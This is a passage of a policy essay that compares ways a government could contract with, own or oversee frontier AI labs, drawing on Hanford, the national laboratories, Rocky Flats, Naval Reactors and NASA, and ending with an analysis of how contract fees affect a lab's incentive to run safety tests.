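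Shares with extra votes could change this. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, Class A shares carry one vote each and Class C shares carry 1,000. If a government held 1 percent of the shares, all of them Class C, and everyone else held Class A, the government would have about 91 percent of the votes. It could then replace a board that ignored it, although the directors would still manage the company. A government that wanted faster or more specific control would have to negotiate it in a contract or a shareholders' agreement. As a shareholder, the government would also profit from the sales of a company it was supposed to regulate, which might make it slower to block a lucrative model.

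### Facts in dispute

Whether investors deserve the gains from AGI is partly a question of values. Most of the other disagreements are about how companies and governments behave, and evidence from earlier public programs can help to settle them. Each view depends on different answers:

| | Hiring the labs works best if... | Public ownership works best if... | Leaving the labs private works best if... |
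|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | A small public team can judge and correct a contractor's work | Officials can direct the work well only if public employees do it | Officials are too slow to direct the work, but can enforce limits on it |
| Pay | Fees can reward care as well as speed | Any profit motive weakens care | The prospect of profit brings in money and talent that fees would not |
| Dismissal | The work can survive a change of contractor | The state cannot replace a lab once it depends on it | Competition disciplines the labs without a public customer |
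| Ownership of results | A contract can secure the weights, the code and enough of the know-how | The state keeps the know-how only if it employs the staff | The state needs access to the models but does not need to own them |
| Divided loyalty | Rules can keep a lab's commercial interests out of its public work | Commercial interests bias the work whatever the rules | Outside shareholders and regulators can restrain a lab's self-interest |
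| Jurisdiction | The home state lets its company keep its promises to other governments | Public owners can protect a project from outside interference better than a company can | Foreign investors and data centers abroad deter the home state from seizing the company |

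## Hanford and the American national laboratories

The plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, are the closest precedent for hiring a company to develop a dangerous technology quickly and in secret. DuPont signed a preliminary contract in December 1942 and started the first full-size reactor 21 months later. Two more followed by February 1945, and the three reactors made the plutonium for the first nuclear test and the Nagasaki bomb. The contract succeeded in producing a weapon in wartime, but its value as a model for AI depends on its terms and on how well they would suit a company in a different position from DuPont's.

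### A reluctant contractor

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, brought in DuPont in the autumn of 1942 to help with a pilot plant for separating plutonium. On October 31 he asked the company to take over the whole plutonium effort. According to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, he told DuPont officials that no other company could do the job and that the outcome of the war might depend on their answer.

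DuPont's leaders had several reasons to refuse. Critics had called the company a "merchant of death" for profiting from explosives in the First World War, and it was already short of technical staff. The leaders also doubted that the process would work. Walter Carpenter, the company's president, later likened the request to "perpetual motion", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. He also feared that an accident might devastate the surrounding area.

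The *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, an agreed statement by the government, the University of Chicago and DuPont, shows how little anyone knew. Laboratories had so far made about four millionths of a pound of plutonium, and DuPont was to build a plant to make about a pound a day. If the cooling water stopped and every safety device failed, the water left in the reactor would begin to boil within three seconds. The reactor might then burst and spread radioactive smoke over the surrounding country.

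DuPont sent engineers to Chicago for three days in November 1942. They reported grave difficulties but no obvious fatal obstacle. The company then suggested that the government compare plutonium with two rival routes to a bomb before committing itself, and lent three employees to the five-member committee that made the comparison. When the government asked again, DuPont repeated that it had no experience in nuclear physics, and it signed the contract only after the government insisted.

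The company wanted to avoid another charge of profiteering, so it had an interest in recording this reluctance, and it later sent Groves corrections to his draft history of the project. But its suggestion that the government look at the alternatives is good evidence that it was not seeking the work, because a contractor that hoped to sell plutonium would have had less reason to suggest this.

### The one-dollar contract

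Groves issued a letter of intent on December 1, 1942, a day before physicists in Chicago achieved the first controlled nuclear chain reaction. On December 21, DuPont signed a letter contract, a short preliminary agreement that let work begin. The parties were still preparing the full contract nine months later.

The government agreed to pay all of DuPont's costs, including a share of its general overheads, plus a fixed fee of one dollar. The company could keep its own pay scales, which were then roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times what the government or a university paid for similar work. DuPont asked for this because of its experience earlier in 1942, when engineers it lent to the University of Chicago went onto the university's payroll, which could not match their usual salaries and benefits. DuPont's managers doubted that their best people would give up company rank and pay to become civil servants,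 even for the war.

DuPont gave up all patent rights arising from the work. The government also took possession of everything the plant produced, including the radioactive waste, and accepted responsibility for the hazards. Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example* (2025) reprints a passage from Groves's memoir that explains why ordinary insurance was impossible. Insurers spread large risks among many firms, so too many people would have learned the secret. It was also impossible to estimate how likely an accident was, how much damage it would do, or how many years might pass before injuries appeared. The government set up a special fund for claims short of a major catastrophe. DuPont controlled the fund, but the government had to approve each payment. President Roosevelt initialed a letter setting out the arrangement.

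Finally, DuPont could leave nine months after the war ended. Groves had to persuade the comptroller general, the government's chief auditor, to accept this unusual combination of terms.

Neither Groves's account nor a 1950 report in TIME shows that DuPont ended up with only 67 cents of its one-dollar fee, as a popular story holds. In Groves's account, the government paid the dollar soon after Japan's surrender in 1945, and auditors then asked for 33 cents back because the contract had not run its full term. The request is plausible, but Groves recalls only that DuPont's officers found it funny and mentions no repayment. TIME, reporting on the company's next contract, instead dated the payment to the previous month and attributed the delay to the time it took to terminate the original contract.

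### Who decided the design

The University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory supplied the science, and DuPont used it to build the plant. Formally, DuPont needed the university's agreement before acting on any major technical decision, and the government had to accept the result, but in practice DuPont led. According to the Department of Energy, the company insisted on complete control from the start, and Groves and Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director, welcomed this because it spared them from coordinating two organizations.

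Some of the physicists resented DuPont's role. Eugene Wigner, whose group had designed the water-cooled reactor that DuPont eventually chose, complained that the company had wasted two months before accepting his advice. He also accused it of stalling work on a rival design that used heavy water, and he threatened to resign. In August 1943 Groves ordered hearings on the dispute and drew up 33 questions for a committee, which recommended several heavy-water reactors as insurance against failure at Hanford. Groves approved only a small experimental one, as DuPont had urged, and Wigner stayed.

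The disagreements did not always run in the direction one might expect, with scientists urging care and a company in a hurry. Several times DuPont was the more cautious party:

- Compton had planned to build the pilot reactor in a forest about 20 miles from downtown Chicago and considered the site safe. DuPont found that 8,750 people lived within five miles, the distance over which one physicist thought an accident could spread lethal radiation. It moved the reactor to Tennessee without consulting him.
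- Enrico Fermi and Wigner thought DuPont's engineers too strict about the precision of parts. An adviser whom Groves sent to check found that they had already relaxed some standards to save time, and he advised them to look for more chances to do so.
- The plan of 1943 called for about 1,500 fuel tubes in each reactor. DuPont insisted on 2,004, over objections from Chicago that such conservatism caused delay.

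When operators raised the power of the first Hanford reactor in September 1944, the reaction faded and stopped. Hanford staff suspected that a by-product was absorbing the neutrons, and within days a physicist at the Chicago group's experimental reactor confirmed that it was xenon-135. The extra tubes saved the project because they could hold the additional fuel needed to overcome the absorption. The reactor reached its planned power in February 1945.

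Groves's own officers could not have done this checking, so he paid the university for a second technical opinion under a separate contract and decided the disputes himself. An AI project could copy this arrangement by paying one lab to train a model and another institution to review each major step. It would also need someone with Groves's authority to settle disagreements.

### Leaving Hanford and starting again at Savannah River

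DuPont asked Groves to find a replacement in September 1945, within weeks of the end of the war. The secretary of war pleaded with Carpenter to keep DuPont on, but Carpenter agreed only to a short extension. General Electric took over Hanford in September 1946.

General Electric, the new operator, demanded more than DuPont had. It too wanted its costs repaid and protection against liability, but it also obtained the right to leave if Congress passed an atomic energy law it found unacceptable, and it would be the sole judge of that. The government agreed to pay for a nuclear power laboratory, which General Electric would run near its base in Schenectady, New York. Unlike DuPont, General Electric was interested in the future uses of atomic energy.

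The handover went smoothly. The state owned the plant, and many of the engineers and technicians stayed at the site. Progress slowed afterwards, and advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that replaced Groves's organization in 1947, doubted whether General Electric could build new reactors. It is hard to blame the slowdown on the change of contractor. The war was over, the commission was new, and only one of its five members had a technical background in the field. The reactors were also wearing out before DuPont left. Their graphite blocks had swollen, and the army shut one reactor down in March 1946 to preserve it.

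In May 1950, after the first Soviet nuclear test, the Atomic Energy Commission asked DuPont to build new reactors, which the company built at Savannah River in South Carolina. DuPont's president was now Crawford Greenewalt, who had been its link with the Chicago physicists. According to the Department of Energy, he demanded full responsibility for design, construction and initial operation, and a letter from President Truman confirming that national security required the project. The other terms were the same as at Hanford. The government repaid DuPont's costs and paid it a fee of one dollar, and DuPont surrendered the patents.

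DuPont had more freedom in building its second plant. The commission chose the basic type of reactor, which one of its own laboratories had developed, but DuPont made hundreds of detailed decisions without the outside checks that Groves and the Chicago physicists had provided at Hanford. The first reactor was running by December 1953, about two and a half years after construction began. DuPont had refused to stay at Hanford for more than about a year after the war, but it ran the second plant for over three decades, until April 1989, and by then the government had far more to lose from its departure.

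### How an emergency contract became a system

Congress allowed the Atomic Energy Commission to keep Groves's method in peacetime, and the management and operating contract grew out of that method. Universities usually ran the research laboratories, and companies usually ran the factories. The University of California operated Los Alamos and later Livermore, the second weapons design laboratory. Sandia engineers the non-nuclear parts of the weapons. The telephone company AT&T ran it through its manufacturing subsidiary from 1949 to 1993 and took no fee or profit.

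DuPont and AT&T may have had motives besides patriotism, since goodwill in Washington could be worth more than a fee to a company the government was suing. TIME noted that the government had three antitrust suits pending against DuPont when the company accepted the Savannah River job. The government was also suing AT&T when the company took on Sandia.

James Ramey, one of the agency's commissioners, described the mature system in about 1964. Only about 7,000 of the roughly 135,000 people working directly in the program were government employees. In *Economy in Government Contracting*, Ramey said in summary that the agency was responsible for "what" and the contractor for "how", and he compared them to a board of directors and its manager. The agency approved long-range plans, budgets, salaries above $25,000 and most subcontracts above $10,000. It also stationed staff at each site to work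 alongside the contractor's managers.

Ramey conceded that a fixed fee gave contractors no financial reason to cut costs. He relied instead on rivalry, with the agency comparing what DuPont and General Electric spent to make the same material. The agency estimated that its cost-reduction efforts saved $95 million in 1963, against annual operating costs of about $2.7 billion. Ramey also claimed that a contractor with nothing to gain from saving money would have no incentive to neglect safety. He was defending his agency when President Johnson wanted departments to use fewer such contracts.

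Today contractors run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, and federal employees run the other, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. Many operators are companies formed for a single contract. The University of California, for example, had to form one with Bechtel and two other companies to keep a role at Los Alamos in 2006. Most operators now earn a fee.

### Rocky Flats

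The system's worst known failure was at Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. The aerospace company Rockwell International ran it for the government from 1975. On June 6, 1989, FBI and Environmental Protection Agency agents raided the plant to look for evidence of environmental crimes. Rockwell lost the contract that year. In 1992 it pleaded guilty to ten offenses, including illegal storage of hazardous waste, and agreed to pay an $18.5 million fine.

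Secrecy had made the violations easier to hide. For decades the Energy Department and its predecessors had largely policed themselves, arguing that atomic energy law exempted their weapons plants from ordinary rules on hazardous waste. A federal court rejected that argument in 1984, but outside inspectors still had little experience with the sites. The department was also poorly placed to catch its contractor, because it wanted the plant to keep producing. The grand jury that heard the evidence wanted to charge individuals from both Rockwell and the department, but prosecutors settled for the company's guilty plea.

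Indemnity weakened the remaining pressure on Rockwell. Neighbors sued Rockwell and Dow Chemical, the previous operator, over plutonium contamination. The companies settled for $375 million in 2016, and the government paid under its indemnity. This protection had been necessary to recruit DuPont in 1942, but it had become a standing term and covered Rockwell even after the company admitted to crimes at the plant.

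Ramey's safety argument fails here, at least as a general rule. A contractor can neglect waste because its customer cares more about output, even when doing so saves the contractor no money. An AI project under pressure to beat a rival country could create the same danger. If the officials who set the training schedule were also the only people allowed to inspect the lab, they would have a reason to overlook its shortcuts. A separate regulator with its own security clearances would be a better safeguard than more inspectors from the project.

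### The opposite complaint

After the raid, the Energy Department sent inspectors to its sites and added many more rules. The laboratories soon complained that they were supervised too closely. In 1995 a task force led by Robert Galvin, a former chief executive of Motorola, reported that the department and Congress were micromanaging the laboratories. It proposed handing them to a nonprofit corporation, but Congress never did so. Twenty years later CRENEL, a commission created by Congress, found that trust between the department and its laboratories had broken down. It urged the department to decide what the laboratories should do and let them decide how to do it, as in Ramey's formula of half a century earlier.

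These complaints came largely from those being supervised, and the department's auditors had different ones. In 1999 the National Research Council cited repeated findings by Congress's audit office that the department awarded contracts with little competition, repaid costs uncritically and supervised its contractors laxly. The council also described attempts at control that had gone wrong. A contract at Hanford had used more than 200 performance measures. At the Nevada site, officials had added targets after the contractor finished the work. Headquarters then insisted on approving all targets in advance, which took an average of ten weeks in 1998.

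In the 1990s the department's supervision was both heavy and loose, so the usual picture of a pendulum between the two is too simple. The department checked a great deal of paperwork without establishing whether it was getting good work at a reasonable price. More rules did not supply the engineering judgment that Groves had obtained from Chicago. The navy's reactor program kept that judgment inside the government and avoided much of this trouble.

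A ten-week wait for approval of each change of target could be intolerable for a frontier AI project. The project would do better to require approval for only a few decisions, such as starting a large training run or moving the weights, and to have people on site who understand those decisions.

### What would carry over to AI

DuPont had no plutonium business and did not want one. It had taken no part in the research behind the Hanford plant, so the government supplied the science. A frontier lab would instead supply knowledge to the government. A company such as Anthropic already owns the models and code, has the experience, and sells the resulting products to millions of people.

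DuPont could work for a dollar because the project repaid its costs and it made its profits on other products. An AI lab would be lending the project the same researchers, and possibly the same chips, that produce its commercial income, so it would want compensation for the sales it gave up. DuPont also lost little by surrendering patents, whereas an AI lab could lose control of its main product.

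The difference also affects how far officials can trust the contractor's advice. DuPont had little reason to exaggerate what plutonium could do, and it stressed the dangers because it wanted protection from them. A lab competing for customers may exaggerate what its next model can do or play down the model's faults. The case for an independent reviewer is therefore stronger in AI than it was at Hanford.

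| Hanford term | Could an AI project use it? |
|---|---|
| Repayment of all costs | Yes, if the lab can separate public from commercial use of its computers |
| Fee of one dollar | Probably not, unless the lab expects some other benefit |
| Company pay scales | Yes, but much AI pay is in shares, so the contract must say who bears that cost |
| Government ownership of the product and patents | For work the project pays for; the lab's earlier code and models need separate terms |
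| Indemnity against hazards | Yes, where no insurer will cover the risk, but not for crimes or deliberate neglect |
| Technical review by a second institution | Yes, if the reviewer does not compete with the lab |
| Right to leave nine months after the war | Only with a fixed date and a duty to train a successor |

General Electric is in some ways a better precedent for frontier labs than DuPont, because it wanted a future in atomic energy. It still accepted a government-owned plant and government direction at Hanford, where it kept a role until 1968. In return, it received a publicly funded laboratory in that field. Frontier labs might accept strict public control of one site in exchange for the larger training runs that MacAskill proposes.

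The contractor's right to leave is the hardest term to adapt. When DuPont withdrew in 1946, the government was the only lawful buyer for what DuPont had learned about making plutonium. An AI lab that withdrew could sell what it had learned in an existing market. The Hanford contract did not need to address this, so a project would have to write new terms for it.

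## How Naval Reactors directs its contractors' technical work

Naval Reactors is the US government office in charge of the nuclear reactors that power submarines and aircraft carriers. Companies run its laboratories, make its components and build the ships, but engineers at its headquarters make all the major technical decisions, according to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), which the office directs. This arrangement is the best evidence that officials can control technical work done by a company's staff.

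### Technical authority and contract supervision

Most officials who oversee contractors practice contract supervision, which means checking that the company has delivered what it promised, on time and at an allowable cost. Technical authority is the power to decide whether a design, procedure or test result is good enough. If a company proposed a cheaper pump for a submarine's reactor, a contract supervisor would check whether it met the specification. Someone with technical authority could change the specification, or reject the pump because a failure would leave the crew too little time to respond.

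Naval Reactors has both powers. Its founder, Hyman Rickover, began by studying reactors after the Second World War at the government's laboratory in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, along with several officers and civilians. The Navy made him head of a new nuclear power branch in 1948, and he also obtained a post in the Atomic Energy Commission, which controlled reactor research.

When Rickover retired in 1982, President Reagan preserved this double role in Executive Order 12344. Under the order (Reagan Library, 1982), one person directs the program in both the Navy and the Energy Department, and must have technical experience of naval nuclear propulsion. The term is eight years, which a NASA study (2003) describes as the longest fixed term in the US military. The secretaries of the two departments can end or extend it only if both agree. A section of the U.S. Code, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*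 (2025), keeps the order in force until the law changes, so a president cannot cancel it alone. Heavy reactor components take four to eight years to make, so the long term means that a director will often still be in office when the parts he approved reach a ship.

### Laboratories, suppliers and training

The office's two main laboratories are Bettis, near Pittsburgh, and Knolls, in Schenectady. Knolls began as the laboratory that General Electric received when it took over Hanford. The government owns both laboratories, contractors run them, and they work only on naval propulsion. In 2018 the engineering company Fluor won the contracts to run them, worth about $30 billion over ten years if the government exercises every option (Seapower, *Naval Reactors Awards Naval Nuclear Laboratory Contracts to Fluor Marine Propulsion*). The director kept his authority when the contractor changed, and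 the current director told the Senate that he directly supervises the laboratories (Houston, 2025).

For each new reactor, Naval Reactors writes the main requirements and chooses one of its two laboratories, Bettis or Knolls, to lead the design. The other independently reviews it. When NASA studied this system, Bechtel ran Bettis and a Lockheed Martin subsidiary ran Knolls. Fluor now runs both, so the review is probably a weaker check than it was, because a reviewer who finds a serious mistake at the other laboratory embarrasses their own employer.

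The office's control extends to the companies that make the parts. In 2003 it had 30 to 35 critical suppliers, many of which made a large share of their products for it. The Pentagon's contract management agency inspected their plants, but Naval Reactors handpicked the inspectors and gave them their technical instructions. Some suppliers have worked with the office for decades, including BWX Technologies, which has supplied more than 420 reactor cores over 70 years, according to Baird Maritime's *BWX Technologies secures $1.4b in naval nuclear propulsion contracts*.

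Naval Reactors also trains the people who judge the contractors' work. Most of its headquarters engineers join straight from college and spend six months on a graduate-level course in nuclear engineering. The director interviews every candidate himself. In 2003 the program's senior managers had worked there for an average of more than 25 years, according to *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*, the then director's testimony to Congress. Bowman argued that the government needs this expertise to be an informed and demanding customer.

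### A design change from proposal to approval

Suppose engineers at Bettis want to replace a valve in a reactor's cooling system. Under the procedure that NASA described in 2003, their proposal would go through these steps:

1. The Bettis engineers write a recommendation without seeking headquarters' agreement in advance, so that the laboratory remains responsible for its own judgment. Specialists in all the related fields review it. If any of them disagree, the recommendation must record their view and explain why the laboratory did not accept it.
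2. The laboratory sends the recommendation to headquarters and the other main contractors. The headquarters engineer responsible for the valve collects comments, questions the Bettis staff and decides how to respond.
3. That engineer writes a reply and circulates it to the colleagues who must agree to it, such as specialists in materials and fluid systems. Each of them considers whether the change is sound in their own field and whether it is suitable overall.
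4. The director receives a copy on pink paper at the same time and can put the reply on hold.
5. If the reviewers cannot settle a disagreement, the objectors write a dissent. The director then hears both sides, and either makes a decision or orders more analysis.
6. Headquarters sends its reply to Bettis. If the laboratory still has a technical objection, it is expected to say so.

Safety specialists take part in these reviews but have no special veto. The office holds all engineers responsible for safety and does not want them to leave it to a separate department. Someone who disagrees can force a discussion with the director but cannot block his decision.

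In 2003, an email could not authorize an action, but urgent equipment problems followed a faster route that still left a written record and included the necessary reviews.

### Officials on site

Naval Reactors keeps its own staff at the contractors' sites. In 2003 it had about 70 at each laboratory and between 6 and 20 at each shipyard. The heads of these field offices and the heads of the main contractors each spoke privately with the director at least every two weeks. The director could therefore learn of a problem even if a contractor's managers wanted to hide it.

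Naval Reactors' field staff audit the work at the laboratories, and the contractor needs their approval for its plan to correct any fault they find. At shipyards and training reactors, the staff make unannounced visits on any shift and can immediately stop an unsafe operation.

The controls are tightest when a shipyard tests a new reactor. Representatives of the shipyard, the crew, the design laboratory and the field office must all agree on the test documents, and the people they assign to watch a test can halt it. Before the first chain reaction, a team from headquarters examines the crew, and the director personally authorizes the start.

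### The safety record

By December 2024, the program's ships had traveled more than 177 million miles on nuclear power, and its reactors had run for more than 7,600 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). By April 2026, the distance had passed 179 million miles, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026).

Distance is a poor measure of safety. NASA's finding that the program had never had a reactor accident in more than 5,400 reactor-years is more useful, and a standard statistical rule shows how much one can infer from it. If accidents happen at random at a constant rate, and none happens in n reactor-years, the highest rate consistent with the record at 95 percent confidence is approximately:

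rate = 3 ÷ n

With n = 5,400, this is one accident in 1,800 reactor-years. The program had 103 reactors at the time, so the record alone could not rule out a rate of one accident about every 17 years. The record is still excellent, but the case for Naval Reactors also depends on evidence about how it works.

The most independent evidence of this kind comes from Congress's audit office, which spent 14 months in the early 1990s investigating safety and environmental practices at the program's sites. The auditors had unrestricted access to staff and records. In a related review in 1991, they read more than 1,700 reports of abnormal events at the land-based reactors, most of them as minor as a blown fuse or a loose wire. They told a House committee that they found no significant deficiencies. Most other accounts are less independent. Bowman was describing his own office, and a Naval Reactors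 official helped write and verify NASA's description of it.

### NASA's different course

NASA gave its contractors much more responsibility for the space shuttle. Under a contract signed in 1996, a single company oversaw production and safety, while the agency followed its work through reviews and performance measures. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), experienced NASA engineers changed jobs and less experienced people took over the monitoring. The agency also dropped tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections and came to rely on the contractor to find and solve problems. A safety panel reviewed the contract in November 1996 and found no unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another team warned that the desire to cut costs was eroding NASA's ability to manage risk.

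The shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. The board that investigated the accident examined three organizations that managed high risks successfully, including Naval Reactors, for lessons NASA could use. It concluded that the shuttle program needed an independent technical authority with complete control over specifications, requirements and exceptions to them, according to Spaceflight Now's summary.

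NASA compared Naval Reactors with its own shuttle program and found that Naval Reactors set requirements its contractors could meet and allowed very few exceptions. The shuttle program set more ambitious requirements, expected to miss some, and let its manager waive each one it missed. The manager could also overrule the engineers who advised him, although they could appeal.

This contrast supports the case for technical authority, but part of the difference in safety comes from the machines. Naval reactors have large safety margins and usually give their operators time to respond, whereas a shuttle failure could become a catastrophe very quickly.

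### How far the example applies

NASA and the Columbia board chose to study Naval Reactors because it was already known for reliability. Neither study looked for other offices that may have used similar rules and failed. Bowman quoted Rickover's warning against copying any single feature of the program: "Each element depends on all the others." For example, an AI project that copied only the written dissents might gain little from them if its director did not understand the arguments.

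The contractors are also unusually dependent on the Navy. Naval Reactors' laboratories have no other work, and many suppliers would struggle to replace the Navy's orders, whereas government work still provides only a small share of a frontier AI lab's income.

Another objection is that naval reactors change slowly, while an AI method can become outdated within months. Reactor designers avoid departing from earlier designs without a clear benefit. With one early exception, every US nuclear warship since the first nuclear submarine, USS Nautilus, has used the same basic type of reactor.

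But the office was also effective when its technology was new. In 1949 it hired Westinghouse to develop a reactor cooled by pressurized water, and in 1950 it hired General Electric to see whether a reactor cooled by liquid metal would suit a submarine. Nautilus went to sea with the Westinghouse design in 1955, less than seven years after Rickover's branch opened, and USS Seawolf followed with the General Electric design in 1957. Seawolf operated successfully until its first refueling, but after comparing the two designs at sea, the office chose pressurized water for all later ships. According to Bowman, the director's practice of reading every proposed action dates from 1949, so close control did not prevent fast development.

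The most serious weakness is that Naval Reactors largely regulates itself. The Department of Energy's budget request for 2027 explains that the office writes and enforces its own reactor safety rules. When the department issued a new safety standard in 2025, it let the director decide how the standard should apply to his own program. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews new naval designs but cannot inspect the fleet's daily work the way it inspects civilian reactors. A similar concentration of power went wrong at Rocky Flats. Naval Reactors may have avoided that outcome because its engineers stay for decades and its crews live beside the reactors, but an AI project could not count on either condition. Such a project should copy the office's technical authority and add an outside regulator.

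### What an AI project would need

The project would need public engineers who could judge a training run for themselves. In 2003 Naval Reactors had about 620 people at headquarters and in the field, and its two laboratories had about 5,500. That is roughly one official for every nine laboratory employees, although the officials also oversaw shipyards and suppliers. An AI project might manage with fewer officials if they had to approve only the most important decisions.

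Recruiting technical staff would be harder for the project than for Naval Reactors, which can hire graduates and train them for a career. The people who know how to train frontier models mostly work at the labs, and their knowledge goes out of date quickly. Hiring 100 of them at $2 million a year each would cost $200 million a year, about 1 percent of Anthropic's annual spending on compute at its rate in the first half of 2026. The project could afford this, but it would probably need an exemption from ordinary civil service pay scales.

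These engineers would also need direct access to the logs, the code and the weights. If a lab wanted to begin a new stage of training in which the model learns to use computers by trial and error, the engineers could test a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, before deciding whether the stage should start. If they saw only a summary from the lab, they would be relying on the lab's judgment.

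An engineer on duty would also need the power to pause the run when a measurement passed a limit agreed in advance, and the project's director could decide whether to resume. Within those limits, the lab would not need to ask permission for every adjustment. This arrangement would let the engineer step in as quickly as a shipyard monitor can, without requiring a formal letter for each change.

The AI industry has begun to consider a weaker arrangement. In September 2026 Anthropic committed itself to having outside evaluators embedded in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. A promise to let evaluators observe does not oblige a lab to obey them. Their role would differ from the two kinds of public oversight as follows:

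| | Contract supervisor | Embedded evaluator who only observes | Technical authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Check that the lab delivers what the contract requires | Assess the models and the lab's precautions | Decide whether a run or design is acceptable |
| Access needed | Invoices, schedules and finished work | Models, staff and records | Code, logs and weights, including checkpoints |
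| Response to a serious fault | Withhold payment or demand a correction | Report it | Refuse approval or stop the run |

An evaluator who found a dangerous fault would have to persuade the lab's managers, or someone with power over them, to act. Evaluators independent of the project could also report on its officials, which a technical authority inside the project could not credibly do.

Embedding could also help a government build technical authority later. Rickover's group learned about reactors at Oak Ridge before it directed any contractor. Public engineers could similarly spend a year or two inside the labs, so that the project has people who can judge a training run before it signs its first contract.

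## How fees affect a contractor's care for safety

Public engineers with technical authority can refuse an unsafe training run, but they cannot watch everything a lab does. Care in the work they don't see depends on what the lab's managers think is worth the time and money, and the fee can change that. Supporters of hiring the labs think a project can design a fee that rewards care as well as speed. Sitaraman and Pascal, who favor public ownership, expect a contractor's duty to its shareholders to interfere with this.

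### What an extra safety test costs the contractor

A lab might expect to spend $1 billion on a training run for the project and to earn $80 million for the work. Late in the run, its engineers might propose a safety test that would cost another $100 million.

Under a fixed-price contract, the project would pay $1.08 billion whatever the lab spends, so the lab would bear the whole cost of the test and lose $20 million. The National Research Council warned that fixed prices can lead contractors to cut costs at the expense of quality. A fixed price also may not protect the state from a large overrun, as the governments that ordered the A400M military transport aircraft discovered.

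Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the state repays the extra $100 million and the fee stays at $80 million. Under an incentive-fee contract in which the contractor bears 20 percent of the extra cost, the fee falls by $20 million, to $60 million, and the state bears the other $80 million. Under an award-fee contract, the state repays the cost, and officials decide afterwards whether the test showed good judgment or waste.

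Now assume that an accident would forfeit the whole fee and that the test would certainly prevent it. Under the incentive-fee contract, the lab earns $60 million if it runs the test. If it skips the test and the probability of an accident is p, it earns $80 million × (1 − p) on average. The test therefore pays the lab only when:

60 > 80 × (1 − p), which means p > 25 percent

A lab that cared only about its fee would skip the test even at a 20 percent risk of an accident. If the accident would do $10 billion of damage, the test would be worth its cost to society at any risk above 1 percent.

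| Contract | Who bears the extra $100 million | Lab's profit if it runs the test | Accident risk above which the test pays the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | Lab | −$20 million | None; the test never pays |
| Cost plus fixed fee | State | $80 million | Any risk above zero |
| Incentive fee, 20 percent share | State $80 million, lab $20 million | $60 million | 25 percent |
| Award fee | State | Depends on the grade | Depends on how officials grade the extra cost |

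The project could correct the incentive-fee contract by raising the target cost to $1.1 billion when it approves the test, so that the fee stays at $80 million. But a lab could propose useless tests at public expense, so the project would need engineers who can judge whether a test is useful.

American policy now favors fixed prices, which give the worst result in this example. The White House's executive order of April 30, 2026, *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting*, criticized "weak performance incentives" in federal purchasing. Inside Government Contracts' *Fixed Price* reports that the order also required each agency to try to renegotiate its ten largest contracts that are not fixed-price. The Energy Department's ten probably include contracts for running its laboratories.

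The rewritten federal rules on contract types, *FAR Overhaul*, make fixed prices the default and require agency heads to justify most large exceptions in writing. Research and development contracts are exempt from this requirement, so a project could probably still reimburse a lab's costs for training a new model. It could not reimburse costs when buying a commercial product or service, such as ordinary access to an existing model.

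The rules also forbid incentive contracts that reward performance or delivery without a cost incentive or constraint. An American project therefore could not reward safety alone and ignore cost. A budget ceiling would probably satisfy the rule, and it would discourage testing less than a formula that cuts the fee by part of every extra dollar spent.

### Fees and commercial revenue

An $80 million fee is small compared with a frontier lab's other business. It would cover less than two days of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, which averaged about $49 million a day in the first half of 2026.

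A lab's public and commercial work may also share staff and machines, so a safety test for the project could delay the lab's next product. If the delay reduced one month's sales by 5 percent, a lab with sales of $3 billion a month would lose $150 million, nearly twice the fee. Even the threat of losing the whole fee would then not make the test worthwhile financially. DuPont, which worked at Hanford for a fee of one dollar, had no plutonium sales that a safety delay could reduce.

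A larger contract would change the comparison. On a $100 billion program, an 8 percent fee would be $8 billion, and the loss from the delay would be minor. The project can make the fee matter by setting it high, though this would also make the lab more dependent on the state.

Commercial revenue can also make a lab more careful. Customers might leave after a serious accident, which could cost the lab far more than any fee. But customers can react only to accidents they hear about, so the lab also has a reason to hide them.

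### Measured and unmeasured work

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the general problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). A worker in their model divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only one of them. Pay has a fixed part and a bonus:

pay = fixed amount + bonus rate × measured output

If the bonus rate is above zero, only time on the measured task earns extra money, so a worker who finds both tasks equally tiring will put all their effort into that task. For example, a school that pays teachers by test scores may get less teaching of anything the test leaves out. If an employer needs both tasks done, the best bonus rate may be zero, provided the worker will make some effort for fixed pay.

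This supports Ramey, the atomic energy commissioner, who had defended fixed fees for nuclear plants on similar grounds almost thirty years earlier. He worried that a contractor with a cost target would skimp on maintenance to meet it. His agency still tried an incentive fee at a General Electric plant in Florida, and the officials involved were enthusiastic about the early results.

The theory depends on what the contractor does without a bonus. A lab on a fixed fee may take care because its engineers want to, or it may put its best people on commercial work. Holmström and Milgrom also argued that an employer who cannot measure performance well may do better to restrict outside work than to raise the bonus. An AI project could similarly require the lab to assign named staff to the public work and reserve chips for it.

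*The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), by Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, models a manager whose contract cannot specify quality completely. The manager can look for ways to improve quality and for cost cuts that lower it. In the model, a private contractor keeps the savings from a cost cut and ignores the harm to quality, so it cuts too much. A public employee needs the government's approval for either kind of change and gets only part of the benefit, so has less incentive to pursue either.

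The main example in "The Proper Scope of Government" is prisons, where a contractor might save money by hiring fewer or less experienced guards and so make violence more likely. The paper's model favors public operation when cost cuts can do serious harm that a contract cannot prevent, and private operation when improvements in quality matter more. Both conditions may hold in AI, because a rushed test could be disastrous but the project also needs better methods of testing. The model assumes that the contractor keeps what it saves, as it would under a fixed price. Cost reimbursement weakens the incentive to cut corners, so the argument against hiring a lab is strongest for fixed-price work.

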